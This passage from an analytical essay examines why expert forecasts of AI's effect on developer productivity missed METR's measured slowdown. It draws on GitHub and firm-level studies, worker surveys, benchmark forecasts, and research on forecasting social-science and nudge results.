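How wrong a forecast looks also depends on what it is a forecast of. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. For those who had adopted every type of tool, up to and including autonomous agents, they estimated these increases:

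| Outcome | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposed changes) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The median machine learning expert in METR's study forecast a speedup factor of 1.5. As a forecast of the increase in output with these later tools, that would be far too low for lines of code and somewhat too high for releases.

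Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, take a single stage of production that gives equal weight to AI output A and human effort H, both starting at 1:

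output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling A raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of A would raise it by only 26% if people did no more than before.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern in data from 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of issues and larger projects they finished did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision.

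Both studies are observational, so firms or developers that adopted AI early may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not control for. But they suggest that someone can be right that AI greatly increases the amount of code written and still be wrong about how much more work gets finished. METR's trial measured something between the two, because it counted the time developers spent revising their code after review but not the time reviewers spent.

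### What workers have reported since

Because experiments have become harder to run, METR has also turned back to surveys. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had changed their work. The median estimate was that AI made their work in March 2026 2 times as valuable as it would have been without AI. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. Two other ways of asking about value in 2026 gave medians as low as 1.4 times.

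When METR asked about speed instead, the median answer was 3 times. Value and speed can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI made no difference to the rest of the week, the person's speed would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times what it was, even though the website may be worth very little.

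METR's first trial was under way in March 2025, so the survey's figure for that month can be compared with the trial. The trial's developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, a speedup factor of about 1.3. METR notes that this forecast is consistent with the survey figure, but the measured factor in the trial was 0.84, a slowdown. Agreement between two sets of beliefs is weak evidence that either is accurate. However, the trial does not directly contradict the survey, which covered other kinds of work and asked about value.

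Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusual views on AI. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of 10 times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected for the overestimates in the first trial, or overcorrected. Their work may also suit AI less well, or give them less freedom to switch to tasks that suit it better. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that explanation is right, people can improve their estimates by learning about past errors, but nobody has measured how much AI helps METR's staff.

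It is also unclear how much people overestimate AI's effect in general. The first trial is still the only study METR knows of that compares self-reports with measurements for the same people and the same outcome, and its gap of about 40 percentage points between the two comes from sixteen developers. Surveys usually give higher figures than experiments, but some of that difference may be due to AI improving, since most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later.

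METR therefore still recommends that AI companies run surveys, as a cheap addition to other evidence. It advises them to ask about value rather than speed, and to survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

### Experts have often underestimated AI's capabilities

The forecasts for METR's trial were too optimistic about AI, but many other forecasts have been too pessimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. It did so by solving five of only 15 problems, but the experts had expected that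 score to take about five years. In a September 2025 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

Even people who work on measuring AI have made this mistake. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher wrote that their 14 January forecasts of AI's software engineering abilities already looked much too conservative by February.

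Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast developments in 2025. The results were more mixed:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
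| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress, so they are not a good guide to what experts in general believed. They overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which is the one most like the work in METR's trial.

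It is possible to underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how much time it saves. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand. A developer lets AI try it first and spends c minutes writing prompts, waiting and checking the result. The AI succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the developer does the task by hand. Then

expected time = c + (1 − p)T

change in completion time = c/T − p

Benchmarks measure something like p, but they contain almost no information about c, which depends on how people work with the tool and how much checking the project requires.

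Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. A forecaster who expects the AI to succeed half the time, and expects using it to take 10 minutes whether or not it succeeds, will predict an average of 60 minutes, or 40% less time. If the AI actually succeeds 60% of the time but using it takes 50 minutes, the average will be 90 minutes, or 10% less. The forecaster will have overestimated the time saved despite underestimating how often the AI succeeds. If using it takes 80 minutes, the task will take 20% longer than without AI, even with the higher success rate.

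METR's experts estimated the effect of tools that already existed, whereas forecasts of benchmark scores are mostly about how fast the tools will improve. Someone can overestimate one and underestimate the other. Revenue forecasts differ from both, because people may pay for a tool that makes work easier or more pleasant, as some of METR's developers found, even if it doesn't make them faster.

### Is a miss like this unusual?

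*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 social science research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast for a study was quite a good guide to its result, so as a group they could tell larger effects from smaller ones. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though expertise in the study's field did not help.

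A closer parallel comes from research on nudges, which are small changes meant to influence behaviour, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) collected 126 trials by two American teams that test nudges for government, covering 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points. The median forecast was 4 points and the mean was 5.8.

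DellaVigna and Linos suggest that the forecasters relied too much on published studies, where the average effect was 8.7 points. Journals had mostly published trials that found an effect, which inflated that average. METR's experts may have made a similar mistake, since their forecasts were close to the average saving in earlier studies of AI coding tools. But people with practical experience were nearly right only in the nudge study, where those who worked on nudges gave a median forecast of 1.95 points. METR's developers, like the experts, expected a large saving.

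*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists predicted behaviour no better than simple rules and models, and often worse. Like METR's experts, they overestimated how well interventions work. In METR's case, a simple forecast that AI makes no difference would have been off by 19 percentage points, while the experts' average forecasts were off by 57 or 58.

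Experts' usual optimism can explain only part of the METR experts' error. The median forecast for the nudge trials was nearly three times the true effect. Cutting their forecast of a 38% saving by the same ratio would leave a saving of about 13%, still 32 points from the measured slowdown. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collected the forecasts for the 100 projects, recommends shrinking forecasts towards realistic benchmarks, but shrinking a forecast saving towards zero cannot turn it into a slowdown.

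The way METR asked the question probably matters less. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) varied the example values forecasters saw, the units, and whether they typed a number or moved a slider. These choices generally made little difference to the forecasts.

The miss may mean that experts lack sound intuitions about how AI affects productivity. Two groups with different training made nearly the same error, and developers who knew the work made a smaller error in the same direction. Sampling error can't explain a miss this large, even though the measured slowdown is barely distinguishable from zero. The unusual setting doesn't fully explain it either, because METR had described the setting to the experts.

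The other reading is that a single small trial is a poor test of expert judgement. The setting limits what these forecasts show about forecasts for other work, though it does not excuse them for this trial. The same experts might have been about right for new programs or for developers working on unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues think AI could help substantially. METR's result also became well known because it was surprising, and people hear less about trials that match experts' forecasts.

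METR collected 88 forecasts of the same number. Experts who read the same studies and use the same tools will tend to be wrong together, so the forecasts are closer to one test of expert judgement than to 88. DellaVigna and Vivalt could see that forecasts were both too high and informative because they had results from 66 projects. With one result, METR could see only that the forecasts were too high. To show whether they can tell where AI helps more and where it helps less, experts would have to forecast the results of many trials, with different tools and kinds of work.
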